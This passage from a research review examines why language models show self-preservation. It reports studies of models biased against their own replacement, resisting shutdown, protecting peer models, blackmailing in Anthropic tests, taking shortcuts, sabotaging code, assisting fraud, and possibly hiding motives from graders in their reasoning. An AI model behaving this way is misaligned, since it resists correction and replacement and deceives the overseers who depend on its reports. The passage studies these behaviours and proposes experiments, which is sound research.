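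If the successor scores 2 percentage points higher, a model might describe the gain as too small to justify the trouble of switching when it plays the system in use, but as a critical advantage when it plays the successor. Migliarini and colleagues measured how often each model contradicted itself by recommending that the company keep the old system only when it was playing that system. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

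A model could score 100% on this test simply by arguing for whichever role it was given. To check for this, Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the cases as outsiders. The verdicts the models gave as the successor mostly matched their verdicts as outsiders, but the models with the highest rates often gave different verdicts as the system in use. The bias therefore came mainly from defending an existing position, not from arguing for any assigned role.

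However, the prompt had assigned that position, and nobody was about to replace the model itself. Imitation is therefore a natural explanation, since human writing contains many arguments for keeping one's job. The assigned task explains less, because both roles came with the same information about which system would work better.

The models' attitudes to particular successors fit more than one explanation. When Alibaba's Qwen3-30B was told that its successor was a further-trained version of itself, its self-preservation rate fell by 8.7 percentage points, or by 16.5 in the version that reasons at length before answering. The model might accept such a successor because it cares about its goals and the successor would probably share them, or because it is imitating people and treats the successor as something like family.

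In a further test with real benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that its low rate in the main test may therefore reflect too much deference rather than careful judgement.

Models have also protected one another, a behaviour called "peer preservation" in University of California research (Fortune, 2026). Keeping another model running doesn't help a model survive, so a drive to survive doesn't explain this behaviour. The researchers suggest that models may have learned it from people, who protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also suggest that models may be generally reluctant to harm other agents. That reluctance could also come from human text, or from developers training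 models to be harmless.

Mao thinks that current models most likely picked up self-preservation from text full of it, because they can't derive the goal themselves. That reason is weak, because it takes only a short chain of reasoning to conclude that a model can't answer the next maths problem after it has been shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning contained much the same thought.

Mao also trained a model on 500 artificial texts that expressed acceptance of one's own end. The model's writing then changed in the intended direction on all five measures. This shows that training text can change how a model writes about its end, but Mao didn't test whether the model became less likely to resist shutdown.

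Chin reports that Claude's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained it on principles of AI safety and stories about well-behaved AIs. Anthropic found that teaching the principles behind good behaviour could work better than giving examples alone, and that doing both seemed to work best.

If stories about AIs can make blackmail less common, other stories may have made it more common. But the new training could also have worked by giving Claude a stronger reason not to blackmail people, whatever the original cause. To show that human text was the source, researchers would have to remove stories about survival from the original training data and find that the behaviour disappeared.

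### Reward during training

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. According to Chin, Palisade suggests that this training may have produced the resistance it observed. Such training often rewards a correct final answer largely regardless of how the model reached it. A model that gets round an obstacle then receives more reward than one that stops, and it may come to treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

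Self-preserving behaviour can arise without anyone rewarding survival. The Khepera robot evolved to recharge because it scored points for driving. Likewise, a model could learn to continue past interruptions because it was rewarded for finished work. Training rewards would then explain why the model tends to finish tasks, which is compatible with explaining its self-preserving behaviour by the task it was assigned.

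There is little evidence that reinforcement learning increases self-preserving behaviour. The three models that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's study all reason at length before answering, an ability that developers usually improve with reinforcement learning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro does too, and it resisted much less. In the study by Migliarini and colleagues, models that reasoned more were less biased. Qwen3-30B contradicted itself in 76.6% of cases without extended reasoning and in 33.2% with it. Judging an upgrade isn't the same as resisting a shutdown, and some of the reasoning models may have recognised the test. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning increases every kind of self-preserving behaviour.

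Researchers could separate the effects of reward from those of imitation by training four versions of one small model. Two would learn from ordinary text, and two from text without stories about people or machines trying to survive. Within each pair, one model would earn rewards only for correct answers. The other would earn the same rewards but lose them whenever it ignored a request to stop.

If human text is the main source of self-preservation, the two models trained on ordinary text should resist shutdown more. If reward is the main source, the two models rewarded only for correct answers should resist more, regardless of their training text. The test should include shutdowns both before and after the model finishes its work, because a habit of finishing tasks should increase resistance only to the earlier ones. Filtering the text would be difficult because so much human writing mentions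 survival, but even partial filtering should reduce resistance if imitation matters.

### Current models

By 2026, some of the best-known results no longer held for the newest models. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's blackmail test. In office tasks published that month by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%.

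Anthropic had trained its models on situations similar to the blackmail test, so the result of zero on that test is weaker evidence that their behaviour has improved more widely. The office tasks were new, so a good result on them is better evidence. However, those tasks were short, and the models had little to gain by staying on after the work was finished.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four other failures in recent models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Chin takes them as signs that the motive behind the blackmail remains and now produces other behaviour. But none of the four, as described, is about avoiding shutdown. They show that a model can stop blackmailing people and still behave badly, which can happen without a single motive behind everything it does.

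A model's written reasoning may also become less useful for finding its motives. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among its topics the exposure of models' reasoning to pressure from grading during training. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to leave out the thoughts researchers most want to see. Rajamanoharan and Nanda relied partly on the model's written reasoning, but they also changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and the results of those changes don't depend on that reasoning.

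The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for self-preservation in language models as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Three reviewers examined 19 studies of self-preservation and related behaviour. They checked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. None of the studies did well on the last point.

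The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its findings may not hold for newer ones. It finds that the evidence leans slightly against models having "situational awareness", which includes knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Situational awareness is hard to measure because models can answer questions about themselves from memorised text. For the same reason, it is hard to test whether a model represents its own continuation.
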